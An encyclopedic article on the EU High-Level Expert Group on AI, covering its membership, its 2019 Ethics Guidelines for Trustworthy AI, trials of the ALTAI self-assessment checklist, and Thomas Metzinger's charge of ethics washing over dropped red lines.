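# The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

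## The expert group and what its guidelines say

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was a panel of 52 people appointed in June 2018 by the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, to advise it on AI. Its best-known product is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April 2019, a voluntary document of about forty pages that sets out seven requirements for AI systems. The group also wrote policy recommendations, a self-assessment checklist and a paper on three economic sectors before its mandate ended in July 2020. The Commission says the seven requirements guided its later legislation on AI. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, saw "ethics washing" in the exercise, meaning ethical debate that serves to postpone or prevent binding rules.

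### Why the Commission set up the group

The group was part of the European Commission's wider AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), published on 25 April that year. The strategy had three aims: to raise investment in AI and its use across the economy, to prepare workers and schools for the changes it would bring, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". Low investment was a large part of the Commission's worry. By the strategy's figures, private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4 to €3.2 billion in Europe, against €12.1 to €18.6 billion in North America. The Commission hoped that a reputation for respecting rights would help European firms compete despite their smaller budgets. It described ethics guidelines as a first step and promised to review existing law "if necessary".

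Recruitment had begun some weeks earlier, on 9 March. In its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the European Commission gave the group three jobs: to advise on policy, to help run an online forum called the European AI Alliance, and to propose ethics guidelines. The group produced two commissioned documents. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains how they differ. The Guidelines are for practitioners, meaning anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI other than as a consumer. The *Policy and Investment Recommendations* are for EU institutions and member states, and cover what governments should fund and regulate. Smuha coordinated the group from inside the Commission, so she is very well informed but hardly neutral.

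The Commission's register of expert groups, reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists the group as "Informal, Temporary". It could not make law, and according to a footnote in the call for applications, the group's documents would not bind the Commission to any follow-up. Members received travel expenses but no pay. They were independent in the sense that the text was their own, but the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, chose them, appointed the chair on the group's recommendation and supplied the secretariat.

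The rules of procedure favoured consensus. If that failed, the group could adopt a text by simple majority, and outvoted members could attach their reasons. None did so for the Guidelines. According to Smuha, every member signed, though a note on the first page says that not all of them agree with every statement in the document. The signatures, including Metzinger's, therefore meant support for the document as a whole.

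### Who sat on it

The Commission had planned for up to 30 members but appointed 52 (30 men and 22 women). It received about 500 applications, according to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making and was a member of the group until October 2018. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia who also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, chaired the group. The computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork became vice-chair in July 2018. Nozha Boujemaa, a French computer scientist, was the other vice-chair and coordinated work on the Guidelines until February 2019.

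Nine members acted as rapporteurs, responsible for the drafting. Five were academics: Virginia Dignum, Nicolas Petit, Aimee van Wynsberghe, Karen Yeung and Metzinger, the group's best-known critic. The other four came from business: Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, Jean-François Gagné of the Canadian company Element AI, Saskia Steinacker of Bayer, and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the group's best-known lobbyist and head of DigitalEurope, the technology industry's main lobby group in Brussels.

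The number of members from industry matters for the later dispute over the text. The usual figures, which need some care, come from *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that AlgorithmWatch published in English. They counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 with the trade associations, which is half the group. They compared these with four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

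In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, Breton (2022) later gave the European Parliament an official count of the final group's 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. Some members had been replaced by then, so the two counts cover slightly different groups. The official industry figure, which presumably includes trade associations since they fit no other category, is 46 per cent of the group, a little under the half that Klöver and Fanta found. The counts differ more on civil society, where the official figure is lower and reaches ten only if the public authorities are included.

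The Guidelines list each signatory's affiliation but no category, so the list does not fully settle the count. It is unclear, for example, whether an investor or a freelance consultant counts as "industry". The list does include at least five trade bodies: DigitalEurope, the engineering federation Orgalim, the German industry federation BDI, the European Banking Federation and an alliance of small digital firms. Klöver and Fanta's figures allow for only three, so they probably counted some of these as companies. Their total of about half still looks right. Their count of four ethicists is correct if the word means philosophers who work on ethics, namely Metzinger, van Wynsberghe, Luciano Floridi and Mark Coeckelbergh. Dignum, a computer scientist whom the same article calls an ethicist, would make five.

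The Commission was open about companies being in the group to represent themselves. Its call for members allowed three kinds of applicant: individuals acting in a personal capacity, individuals representing an interest shared by several organisations, and organisations that would send a delegate. Only the first kind had to declare conflicts of interest. Breton defended the number of companies by saying that the group needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors. Smuha adds that businesses were the ones who would have to apply the result.

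### From draft to checklist

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 April 2018 | The Commission publishes its AI strategy |
| 14 June 2018 | The Commission appoints the 52 experts |
| 18 December 2018 | The group publishes a draft of the Guidelines |
| 1 February 2019 | Public consultation closes with more than 500 comments |
| 8 April 2019 | The Guidelines appear |
| 26 June 2019 | The Recommendations appear; a pilot of the Guidelines' checklist opens |
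| 1 December 2019 | The pilot closes |
| 17 July 2020 | The group presents the final checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) |
| July 2020 | A paper on three sectors appears; the mandate ends |

The last paper, *Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations*, covers the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing together with the Internet of Things. Many summaries leave it out. The original plan included only the two commissioned documents, but the European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year after June 2019, which gave it time for the pilot and both 2020 papers.

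The group's first year was rushed. Smuha counts nine in-person meetings before the group adopted the Guidelines, and reports heavy criticism of the timetable, some of it from members. The group had wanted to test the checklist on a few real uses of AI before releasing it but didn't have time, so the pilot came after publication.

### Three components, four principles, seven requirements

The central term is "trustworthy AI", which the group defines by three components that must hold throughout a system's life cycle. The AI must be lawful, complying with all applicable law; ethical, respecting ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. The definition also covers the people and organisations around the software, so a sound model run by a careless operator would not qualify.

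The December draft had only two components, with law and ethics together in the first. Commenters objected that this blurred the difference between what developers must do and what they ought to do. Some feared it would make ethical promises look like a substitute for legal duties. In response, the group set up a small legal task force, Smuha reports, and made law and ethics separate components. It then wrote guidance only on the ethical and robust components. The Guidelines treat lawfulness as a precondition and do not explain how to achieve it.

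The Guidelines are voluntary. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, described them as non-binding and said they create no new legal obligations. A company that ignores them faces no penalty for doing so, although the same conduct may break laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The group stated that it did not intend the text to replace or discourage regulation.

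From there the document moves from the abstract to the concrete in three chapters. The first starts from fundamental rights in the EU's Charter and in international human rights law, including dignity, individual freedom, equality and the rule of law. The group derives four principles from them:

- Respect for human autonomy: people who deal with an AI system must keep effective control over their own decisions, so the system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them.
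- Prevention of harm: AI systems should neither cause harm nor make it worse, and developers should pay special attention to vulnerable people.
- Fairness: benefits and costs should fall justly and without unfair bias, and people should be able to contest a decision and seek redress.
- Explicability: the purpose and abilities of a system should be open, and those whom a decision affects should get an explanation as far as possible.

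The draft had a fifth principle, beneficence, or doing good, which the final text omits. Smuha lists it among the points that most divided the group. She adds that such disagreements were often not between industry and everyone else.

The second chapter turns the principles into the seven requirements.

1. Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed choices about a system, and someone should be in a position to oversee it. Depending on the case, that person may step in at each decision ("human-in-the-loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop"), or decide whether and when to use it at all ("human-in-command").
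2. Technical robustness and safety: a system should withstand attacks and errors, give accurate and reproducible results, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers should protect personal data, check the quality and integrity of the data they use, and control who has access to it.
4. Transparency: developers should keep records that let others trace how a system reached a decision, explain its decisions in terms that suit the audience, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine.
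5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should remove unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and consult those whom the system may affect.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers should consider a system's effects on the environment, on social life and on democracy, with future generations in mind.
7. Accountability: auditors should be able to examine a system, its makers should report and reduce its negative effects, and people whom it harms should have a way to get redress.

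These requirements apply to every kind of AI, but the effort needed to meet them depends on the stakes. For example, the European Commission says that a system that might recommend an unsuitable book needs far less supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer. The third chapter breaks each requirement into questions for developers to ask themselves. This checklist went into the pilot and became ALTAI.

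### When principles conflict

Commenters on the draft asked what a developer should do when two principles conflict, and Smuha attributes the final text's section on trade-offs to their requests. The group's example is predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Such a system may serve the principle of prevention of harm by reducing crime, but it may do so through surveillance that infringes on people's liberty and privacy, which conflicts with the principle of respect for human autonomy.

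The group gives no formula for resolving conflicts between principles, but it says that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals, and it asks practitioners to reason from evidence rather than intuition. Under the accountability requirement, developers should identify the interests and values at stake, state the trade-offs openly, and judge the risk they pose to ethical principles and fundamental rights. Whoever makes the decision must answer for it, document it, and keep checking that it is still appropriate.

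The group writes that some fundamental rights are absolute and "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form".

It is hard to tell how much this limit rules out. The group gives only one example of something absolute, human dignity. Liberty and privacy, the interests at risk in the policing case, are not absolute in EU law, because the Charter lets legislators restrict both where doing so is necessary and proportionate. Predictive policing therefore seems to be a case where developers may balance competing interests, and readers learn from the example how to weigh them but not what the result should be. The organisation that wants to build a system also decides, at least at first, whether the project has reached the absolute limit, because the guidelines are voluntary and provide no outside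 body to judge.

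## The case for the guidelines: principles turned into questions a developer can answer

By 2019 there were already many sets of ethical principles for AI, and Denmark, Finland, Germany, the UK, Singapore, Japan and Canada were working on their own. Smuha thinks this was good for public debate but unhelpful to a firm operating across the EU that wanted to know which set to follow. She argues that the group chose a firmer foundation for the Guidelines than most earlier lists had, and went further towards practice.

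The guidelines are based on fundamental rights, which every EU member state has already accepted in the Charter. A list of values would be easier to challenge, since anyone could ask whose values they are. According to Smuha, starting from rights also helped 52 people with very different backgrounds find common ground, and made the text easier to accept outside Europe. She admits that countries which recognise the same rights do not enforce them equally. Agreement on dignity also doesn't settle what an employer may do with a CV, so much depends on the practical part of the guidelines.

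Smuha writes that the group wanted to stop voluntary guidelines from becoming "an empty PR-exercise", so it tried to work out what a developer should do to protect, say, human autonomy. She compares the result with the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a month later and 42 countries adopted. The OECD principles cover much the same ground, but the Guidelines are more detailed, call for audits of riskier systems and come with a checklist. This comparison seems fair. Her further claim, that the spread of the group's ideas confirms their soundness, is weaker, because several of the group's members also sat on the OECD's expert group.

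DataEthics.eu, which group member Gry Hasselbalch co-founded, offers a more modest defence in *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. It says organisations get the most out of the checklist by engaging actively with its questions, which should prompt reflection and then action.

### From a right to a question: ranking job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software scores their CVs, and a recruiter reads the top 20.

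The Guidelines explain dignity as treating people as moral subjects and not merely as objects to sort and score. Ranking software sorts and scores people, so the right to dignity applies to it, but that right can hardly ban ranking, since employers ranked applicants long before they had computers. The group understands liberty to include the freedom to make decisions about one's own life. A hidden score that keeps people out of jobs may reduce that freedom.

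The group derives the principle of respect for human autonomy from these rights. In this case, it protects both the recruiter, who should be able to question the ranking, and the applicant, who should know that software produced the ranking and be able to ask a person to review it.

The principle leads to the requirement of human agency and oversight. Under agency, the group points to a right in EU privacy law not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. In hiring, the three forms of oversight would look like this, and an employer may combine them:

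- Human in the loop: the recruiter reads every application and treats the score as a second opinion. This gives applicants the most protection but loses most of the time saved.
- Human on the loop: the software filters applicants by itself, while the recruiter checks samples, watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong.
- Human in command: the employer decides whether to use the software at all, perhaps for some jobs and not others, and can withdraw it.

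The last layer is ALTAI, the final version of the checklist. The questions below paraphrase ones that appear in two studies of it. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) is a review, and *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial on car software. The right-hand column applies the questions to the hiring example.

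| ALTAI question | What the employer would need to find out |
| --- | --- |
| Does the system guide or take decisions that affect people? | Who never gets a reading because of the ranking? |
| Could users rely on it too much? | Do recruiters ever pick someone from below the top 20? |
| Which form of oversight applies? | Is it the same for applicants above and below the cut? |
| Have the overseers had training? | Do recruiters know what the score measures and where it tends to fail? |
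| Can someone detect and respond to unwanted effects? | Does anyone compare the shortlists by sex, age or ethnicity? |
| Is there a safe way to stop it? | Can the recruiter go back to reading CVs by hand halfway through? |
| If it learns by itself, are there extra controls? | Who checks the software after it has learned from new hires? |

An employer in this position would probably say that a human makes the final decision. That is true for the 20 applicants whose CVs the recruiter reads, but the software has in effect rejected the other 380. Anyone who answers the third question carefully will notice this. This is the defenders' strongest case, because the principle "respect human autonomy" would not have exposed the problem on its own.

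ALTAI is less helpful for deciding what to do next. It doesn't specify how many of the 380 a person should read, or how large a gap between men and women on the shortlist is too large. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the same complaint, that ALTAI provides no assessment criterion. Two employers could therefore give identical answers and reach opposite conclusions about whether their oversight is good enough.

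The group recommends that organisations carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start on ALTAI. For the hiring software, this would include checking whether it discriminates by gender or ethnicity. But Radclyffe and colleagues point out that private companies rarely do such assessments, and that skipping or failing one has no significant effect on the ALTAI result. They call this an urgent oversight, and it is awkward for a framework whose defenders stress its basis in rights.

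### How the pilot list became ALTAI

More than 350 stakeholders took part in the 2019 pilot of the checklist, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They could fill in a survey, share good practice on the European AI Alliance forum or volunteer for an in-depth interview. DataEthics.eu reports separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents, and fifty interviews with selected companies. The total therefore covers very different kinds of involvement, and it is unclear how many organisations tried the whole list on a real system.

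The feedback called for improvements to the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's website for the finished tool, describes the changes. The group shortened the list, cut overlapping questions, removed ambiguous adjectives and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also let users skip questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant.

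The list of questions is still long. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, counts 63 and warns that they need more than a yes or no answer. Borg and colleagues use a numbering that reaches 69, excluding sub-questions. Of these, 21 concern technical robustness and safety, and only five concern transparency.

A team led by Barry O'Sullivan, the group's vice-chair, built a prototype web version of ALTAI at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a team that includes developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. At the end, users receive a list of recommendations and a spider diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements.

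The diagram and the recommendations seem to come from different answers. Some questions are only for describing the system, others trigger recommendations, and a third set lets users rate their own compliance with each requirement. The diagram shows what the group calls the "self-assessed level of adherence", so the scores are probably, at least in large part, the organisation's own ratings. Radclyffe and colleagues note that the tool does not make clear how much each question counts.

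This may explain an odd result in *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a 2025 study of a voice assistant for factories. A team with business and technical backgrounds completed ALTAI for the assistant. It scored lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other five requirements, yet ALTAI produced no recommendations for either. If scores and recommendations do rest on separate answers, a team can easily score poorly and get no advice on how to improve.

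### Trials on real and planned systems

Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, researchers at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, ran the most informative trial and published it in 2026 as *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*. They studied an online marketplace for used goods that had bought an AI component to recommend products to shoppers. The three researchers, whose combined expertise covered human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, each assessed the component separately. Two of the marketplace's senior employees, a manager and a technical lead, completed a fourth assessment together.

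The researchers had already practised on the human oversight section and compared notes, but the scores still differed widely. For transparency, one researcher gave the component zero, the other two gave it about 3, and the company gave it about 4. For fairness, the researchers' scores were zero, about 3 and below 1, while the company's was between 1 and 1.5. The scores were closest on technical robustness, where all of them were fairly low.

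Lack of information explains part of the spread. The researchers had no documentation of the model, its training data or any bias tests, and the company could not answer several questions about the component's internals either, because it had bought a standard product. The tool has no "don't know" option, so everyone had to guess. Some assessors probably treated missing information as a failing, while others gave the benefit of the doubt. Tokas and colleagues did not ask the supplier for its documents, because they wanted to reproduce the position of an ordinary buyer. The trial therefore doesn't show how well assessors would agree with full information. The researchers expect some disagreement to remain even then, since questions about fairness and social impact involve value judgements.

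They nevertheless found the process useful for identifying concerns and discussing them across disciplines. But when the company's representatives were asked how useful the analysis was for evaluating the component, and whether it had given them any insight that would affect the service, they answered "Very little useful", though they also called the method "very thorough". They felt that the questions suited firms that develop their own AI. Some of the advice also fit poorly, such as the recommendation of a stop button, which is hard to make sense of for a list of suggested purchases. The company's opinion should probably carry more weight than the researchers', because the group wrote ALTAI for organisations like it.

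ALTAI did better when Borg and colleagues applied it to software they were building. Their prototype, SMIRK, uses radar and a camera to detect pedestrians and brake the car. Two of the eight authors drafted an assessment, two more joined them to revise it from an ethical perspective, and four engineers from industry then checked it. To make the exercise realistic, the team imagined a supplier, "Company X", that would sell the system to a carmaker.

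They judged most of the list applicable and classed SMIRK as human-on-the-loop, since it brakes without asking the driver. But they set aside the questions about direct interaction with users, those about accessibility, and the whole section on societal and environmental well-being, which they considered too broad for a parts supplier. The expert group lets organisations pick the elements that suit them, so a developer can complete the assessment with one of the seven requirements unexamined. The researchers had trouble with a question asking for their definition of fairness, since ALTAI offers no definitions to choose from, and they wrote their own. They also found that most of the accountability questions overlapped with those on safety or transparency, although the expert group had tried to remove such duplication after the pilot.

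Reports from health and education are mixed. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* covers pilots in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, whose partners called the tool reliable and easy to use. They were giving their impression of the tool, whereas the SINTEF trial found that different assessors did not reach similar results with it. The same article describes a related study in which researchers were unsure whether ALTAI's definitions covered their work and asked for a collection of worked examples. In education, *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist*, a 2025 study of Italian universities, describes ALTAI as having some value for self-assessment but no connection to educational validity, meaning whether a test measures what students have learned. A university could therefore give good answers about a grading system's privacy and oversight even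 if the system gave students the wrong grades.

ALTAI's choice of topics has held up better than its format. Bayerl (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, describes a European project called AIOLIA in which practitioners in six settings drew up their own ethical principles for AI. The resulting 12 principles largely match ALTAI's, though the emphasis differed between settings. Some groups, for example, were more concerned about workers losing skills. This is decent evidence that the seven requirements cover what practitioners worry about, although after six years some participants may well have known the list already.

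Trials in which ALTAI changed a working system are hard to find. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues describe many measures, including a dashboard light to show when the system is ready to intervene, a button for drivers to report needless braking, and outside audits. But these are plans for an imaginary company, and some of the most important safeguards were already part of the design. The Norwegian marketplace reported no changes. According to the Italian study, an earlier trial on software that predicts student performance identified vulnerabilities, which is useful but doesn't show that they were fixed.

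Many companies may never reach the checklist. *Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese, Khan and Mohanani, 2023) reports interviews with ten managers and consultants from ten Finnish software companies, using the seven requirements as a reference. The interviewees generally treated privacy as a legal requirement and gave little specific thought to the other six. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but people who agree to talk to AI ethics researchers are presumably more interested in the subject than most.

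### What self-assessment can show

Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed ALTAI's design but did not test it on a system. Their verdict is broadly favourable. They call ALTAI "a great step in the right direction" because it moves the discussion from principles to procedures. They also praise it as an objective tool with measurable results, which is hard to reconcile with the SINTEF scores.

Their criticisms are more convincing. ALTAI applies the same standard to a start-up trying out its first model and to a large technology company with AI at the core of its business. It makes no allowance for risk, so software that assigns aeroplane seats is rated on the same scale as software that flies the plane. Organisations also cannot see how they compare with similar ones, which the authors consider the most useful information a rating can offer. They worry that small firms will avoid the tool because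 a low score looks bad even when it is appropriate for their stage of development.

A completed ALTAI can show that an organisation has considered a question and, if several people fill it in separately, where they disagree or lack information. It does not establish that the answers are true, and the group states in its disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. The results are also confidential to the user. In the hiring example, a rejected applicant would have no right under ALTAI to see the employer's answers, and no outsider would check them.

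Radclyffe and colleagues compare self-assessment to marking one's own homework and favour independent audits like those in financial reporting. They also argue that ALTAI can protect a company's reputation, because if a system with a high score fails, the company can say it did everything reasonably expected of it. But a company that had scored itself far too generously could say the same, which is a reason to have someone else check the score.

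One proposed remedy is to rely less on personal judgement. In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) treat the requirements and their components as a network and score them with PageRank and TrustRank, two algorithms designed for ranking web pages. This could make the scoring more consistent, but someone still has to judge what goes into the network and how its parts connect.

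Asking for evidence along with each answer looks more promising. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* does this for medical AI. A hospital would demonstrate human oversight by producing the controls that let a clinician overrule the system, its rules for escalating doubtful cases and its training materials. An employer with ranking software could keep similar records, such as how often recruiters choose someone ranked below the cutoff and the sex and age of shortlisted candidates. An outside auditor could then check whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking, which the employer's ALTAI answers alone would not establish.

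## The case against: Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

Metzinger published his criticism within a day of the Guidelines' release, in an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He had signed the document, and he agreed with its defenders about its foundations. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) quotes him calling the legal basis in European fundamental values "excellent" and the choice of ethical principles "at least acceptable". But he thought the drafting had destroyed the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger write passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment.

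The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces more of the op-ed. In it Metzinger calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and also "the best in the world on the subject". The two verdicts are compatible, because he thought the United States and China had nothing comparable. His case against the text combines five claims that need different kinds of evidence:

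- Industry dominated the group.
- The group dropped the red lines, meaning uses of AI to rule out whatever their benefits, that it had asked him and Urs Bergmann to define.
- It cut the warnings about long-term risks.
- "Trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy.
- Companies cultivate ethical debate to buy time and put off binding rules.

The group's membership supports the first claim, since about half the members came from companies or trade associations. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP in effect had three voices: its own AI expert, the lobby group DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. She also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection, given how much AI depends on data. But the drafting history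 is better evidence than the membership for whether industry controlled the text.

### Who dropped the red lines

The group set out to write red lines. The European Commission's slides for an October 2018 meeting in Helsinki list a session called "Red Lines (Urs & Thomas)". The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the agenda for 8 November, lists the same two men as leaders of a subgroup on the subject. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that they held several workshops and agreed on forbidden areas, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

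According to Metzinger, many industry members then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document. Pachl names Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope as the member who did most to play down the risks of AI and who made sure that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the account comes from two people who lost the argument, and neither says how the rest of the group divided. The account is plausible, but "industry" is too broad a word for the opposition, since Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, came from a company himself.

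One reply is that a compromise among 52 people needed industry's consent, and the voting rules support this. By Klöver and Fanta's count, industry held half the seats, so its members could together have blocked any red line, even in a simple majority vote. This explains the result without assuming that the companies acted in bad faith. It also strengthens Metzinger's complaint about membership, because the Commission had picked a group that could not adopt a ban if industry's members all objected.

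### The draft and the final text compared

Klöver and Fanta report that "red lines" no longer appears in the final Guidelines. It doesn't appear in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) either, so the group must have dropped it between the November meeting and 18 December, before the public had seen anything. The draft covers all four areas above, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". In a note, the group says that its members had not agreed how far these areas raise concerns, and asks the public for its views.

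A comparison of the two published texts therefore misses the main decision, which was to turn prohibitions into concerns, but it does show what happened to each topic afterwards.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring of citizens | Rules out systematic scoring by government in one passage; in another, treats large-scale moral scoring as a danger | Requires a clear justification and proportionate, fair measures; extends the warning about moral scoring to private companies |
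| Automatic identification | Presumes that people have not consented, unless existing law or core values clearly warrant the use | Requires a clear basis in existing law; where that basis is consent, the consent must be meaningful and verified |
| Covert AI | A person "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a machine | A person should always know |
| Autonomous weapons | Warns of an arms race, but notes that such weapons can reduce collateral damage; supports a European Parliament resolution | Keeps the warning and the support; drops the remark about collateral damage |
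| Long-term risks | Names three, with a footnote explaining each | Mentions hypothetical concerns in a short paragraph; moves the examples to a single footnote |
| Conflicts between principles | Says there is no set way to resolve them | Adds that some rights are absolute and that some systems should not go ahead |

Scoring is Metzinger's best example. The draft says that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". This amounts to a red line, and the final text has no equivalent. But the draft is inconsistent. A few pages later, it describes scoring by public authorities as dangerous "especially" when it breaches fundamental rights or lacks a legitimate purpose, which suggests that some scoring might be acceptable. The group resolved the contradiction in favour of the weaker passage. A government that wanted to score its citizens could not have justified doing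 so under the December sentence, but it could try to meet the April test.

The changes on identification weaken the guidelines in one way and strengthen them in another. The final text drops the presumption that people have not agreed to being identified by a machine, which would have put the burden of proof on whoever runs the cameras. But it also closes a loophole, because the draft would have accepted "the protection of core values" as a justification where no law existed. On covert AI, the change from "has to" to "should" matters less than it seems, because neither document is binding and both make developers responsible for telling people they are dealing with an AI.

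The passage on weapons comes closest to a surviving red line. Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh explain in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the European Parliament's resolution, passed by 566 votes to 47, called for negotiations on a binding international ban. By supporting the resolution, the Guidelines indirectly support a ban. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger recalled that many members of the group wanted restrictions, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. He says the arms lobby kept weapons out of the Commission's later bill, but he gives no evidence, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states anyway.

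The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of steady dilution. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. Yet the statement that some fundamental rights are absolute appears only in the final text, so the group added it after the draft. Metzinger knew of the change. In his slides from March 2019, on the European Parliament's website, he complains that there are no non-negotiable red lines "any more" and then notes that a situation may allow no ethically acceptable trade-off.

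Metzinger's criticism is wrong about principles, since the group did set an absolute limit, but he is right that it named no use of AI that crosses it. A red line is useful mainly because it settles a case before anyone has invested in the product.

Metzinger's complaint about case studies is also justified. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had promised that the final version would apply the checklist to four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The final version included none of them. The rushed timetable seems enough to explain the omission, but it was still a loss, because a worked example on police profiling would have forced the members to say what they would refuse.

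### The long-term risks

The passage on long-term risks was cut the most. The draft lists three possibilities: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them), and a general AI that keeps improving itself without supervision. It concedes that all three may be very unlikely, but argues that the possible harm is great enough to justify funding research into them.

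The draft's footnotes give the reasons. Conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, and some might have to be given rights. Artificial moral agents could make it harder to hold humans responsible. A self-improving system could drift away from human values even if its designers had carefully built them in.

Klöver and Fanta write that the section "disappeared completely" apart from a footnote. This slightly exaggerates the change, since the final text keeps a short paragraph asking for regular assessments of such concerns. But the reasons for concern are gone, and the footnote records only that some people consider superintelligence, artificial consciousness and the like examples of long-term concerns, while many others find them unrealistic.

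Industry does not seem to have been the main obstacle. According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. Klöver and Fanta are the only source for this, and they report no response from Dignum or Floridi. They mention that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board, which a critic of industry might cite, but they mention no such link for Dignum. The simpler explanation is that experts disagreed. Many people working on AI ethics in 2019 thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from harms that were already happening.

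Dignum and Floridi were also among the most influential voices on the ethical part of the text. The draft took its five principles from AI4People, a project whose main paper had Floridi as first author and Dignum as a co-author. When Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote in 2020 that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf", they were complaining that the Commission had ignored the group in preparing its White Paper on AI. The phrase would be wrong as a description of how the Guidelines came about, because ethicists had a good deal of influence over them, and some used that influence against Metzinger.

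Metzinger returned to the subject in *Applied ethics* (2025), a short article for *Frontiers in Science*. He writes that in 2019 "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" still dismissed artificial consciousness, and adds, "Now it is everywhere." He cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is far above 0.1 per cent, and that even a smaller chance would be too large to ignore.

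Metzinger considers the most immediate danger, though, to be that large numbers of people will wrongly believe a machine is conscious, and he suggests forbidding language models to call themselves "I". The Guidelines come closer to addressing this concern than he acknowledges. Their passage on covert AI, like the draft's, warns that mistaking machines for people can lead to attachment and influence.

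His charge of short-sightedness now looks mostly right. Both versions of the Guidelines assume that AI is "domain-specific", meaning that each system does one kind of task, and general-purpose language models have made that assumption obsolete. If the group had kept the longer passage, it would have had a starting point for later work.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger objects to the document's title on conceptual grounds, arguing that machines cannot be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Philosophers often draw a similar distinction between relying on a bridge, which can collapse, and trusting a person, who can also betray you. He also worries that if an untrustworthy company or government gets good, robust AI, it will behave badly more effectively, and that the label "trustworthy" on the software will help it do so. He concludes that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is really about developing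 future markets, with ethics as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

The group had anticipated part of this. Its draft already says that trust in AI includes trust in how people build and use it, the laws that govern it, and the businesses behind it. The final text goes further by accepting in its glossary that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines. The group's definition also covers the people and organisations around a system, so a dishonest government would not meet it.

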